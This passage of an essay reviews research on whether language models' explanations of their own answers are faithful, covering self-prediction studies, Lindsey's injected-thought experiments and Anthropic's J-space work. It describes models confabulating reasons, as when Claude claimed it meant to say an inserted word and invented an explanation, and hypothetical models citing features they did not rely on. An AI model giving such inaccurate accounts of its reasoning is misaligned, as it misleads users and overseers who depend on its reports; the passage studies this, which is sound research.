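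2. A model makes similar decisions about similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

Herrewijnen and colleagues give reasons to doubt all three. A language model may give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. Removing a comma can change its answer. It may also give the same verdict on a review after researchers have deleted every word that expresses an opinion, because it can rely on what it learned in training.

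Randomness is a good objection to any test that runs a model once, but researchers can measure its effect. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always knew each model's most likely answer. This predictor would achieve a normalised gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35 per cent for both, so randomness accounts for only about a third of the shortfall from 100 per cent for Qwen and a seventh for Gemma.

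The other objections seem weaker. If a missing comma changes a diagnosis, an explanation that cites only the patient's symptoms is incomplete, and a test that reveals this is working properly. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that if the verdict stays the same after the words cited in an explanation are deleted, that can be evidence against the explanation. This evidence is not conclusive, because the model may have more than one way to reach its verdict.

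They propose that researchers should also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions. A doctor could treat a model's explanation as an argument to weigh, regardless of what produced the diagnosis. But they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so usefulness doesn't replace faithfulness. They also claim that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. Researchers have also tried to test this.

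### What would count as looking inward

Cheah and colleagues' models may have learned only a general theory, for instance that words about secrecy tend to change judgements of motive. One way to find out is to give an outsider the same information, as Binder and colleagues did in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and a second to predict the first from records of its behaviour. If self-prediction needed only a good theory, the second model should have done equally well, but the first predicted itself better. It had this advantage only on simple tasks, and the models are now old.

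Even on those tasks, the first model's advantage need not involve any insight into its reasons, because it could predict its answer by silently answering the question. A man can likewise predict that he would order the omelette by imagining the menu, without knowing why he prefers it. Self-prediction is therefore better evidence that a model knows what it will do than that it knows why it will do it.

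In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan do not count a model's description of how it composed a piece of creative writing as introspection. But they do count it as a minimal form of introspection when a model correctly infers its own temperature setting.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate and must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a language model because it was trained to say so fails this second condition. The description also must not rely on reading the model's own earlier output. This would rule out a model that noticed that its last paragraph was wild and concluded that its temperature must be high.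 Finally, the model must register the state as its own before describing it. A model that completes "I am thinking about" with "love" merely because something pushed it towards that word has not recognised anything. Lindsey says that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this last condition.

### Injected thoughts

Lindsey tested models by planting a state in them, so he knew what a correct report would be. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. He recorded the activations for a particular word, subtracted the average for other words, and added the result to the model's activations during a different conversation. He had told the model that he might inject a thought this way, and asked whether it noticed one.

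With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. When Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capital letters, the model reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. The injections did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions that it normally answered no to, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the result.

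Lindsey acknowledges that the model may have invented everything else in these reports. For example, the experiment could not confirm the model's claim that a thought seemed "overly intense". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large models whose inner workings are open to outside researchers. These models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify it, and often guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate rates of detection and no false alarms. They attribute the ability largely to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

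Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking for a reason. He showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its answer to be an unrelated word, "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it wrote that the word was an accident. He then repeated the conversation with the pattern for "bread" added to the model's activations before the forced word. This time the model claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up an explanation of how the word had come to mind, though it conceded that the explanation was strange. Adding the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect.

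So the model's claim about its intention depended on an earlier internal state, as introspection requires. But that state had not produced the word, which Lindsey had inserted. The model's explanation was a confabulation, much like those of people who gave reasons for choosing photographs they had not chosen. A model may therefore have some access to what it was about to say and still invent its reason for saying it.

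### Contents that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for identifying which of a model's internal representations it is ready to put into words at a given moment. They called these representations the J-space. The model can report what is in the J-space, hold something there when told to, and use it for unwritten steps in its reasoning. For example, according to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent.

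The idea comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, which holds that only a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). For self-explanations, it matters only that some of the model's processing is available for report, whether or not any of it is conscious.

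Most of the processing behind a language model's answer evidently isn't available for it to report. According to Anthropic, most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, doesn't involve the J-space. When the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space, it could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more complex abilities.

This suggests that a model could explain some answers much better than others. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had earlier asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and found that it went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, it answered "Sacramento". If a step like "Texas" passes through the J-space, the model could report it afterwards. The estimate that 36 plus 59 is near 92 may never enter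 the J-space, and the model would then have to repeat the usual human explanation of addition. That is a guess, since the researchers studied the addition and the J-space with different methods.

### A good theory of oneself

Suppose a model answers "Austin" and then explains that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. It might give this explanation only because anyone would, and it might have given the same one if it had memorised the answer. By Lindsey's standard, the explanation would be accurate but not introspective. It would still correctly explain the answer, because the model did get to Austin by way of Texas. Whether an explanation is true depends on what produced the answer, not on how the speaker found out.

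An explanation that comes from a theory can therefore be a real explanation, but an explanation can also improve predictions without being true. Imagine a model that estimates people's incomes from their education but always cites their occupation. Because people with degrees tend to have certain jobs, its explanations will help a predictor most of the time, but they will fail for a gardener with a doctorate. A gain in prediction supports an explanation only if some of the test cases separate the cited feature from others that usually go with it. Mayne and colleagues' cases often do this, since only one or two features change at a time, but it is hard to be sure they do so for every explanation.

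Access matters most when no sensible theory would suggest the true explanation. Someone explaining a loan decision would think of debts and income, not of a small advantage for applicants from minority religions. A model that relied on the ordinary theory of lending would leave religion out, however well its explanations predicted other decisions. To report that influence unprompted, the model would need some access to what had affected its answer. The experiments with injected thoughts suggest that models have a little access of this kind, but Claude Opus 4.1 missed or misidentified the injected concept about four times out of five, even though Lindsey had told it what to look for.
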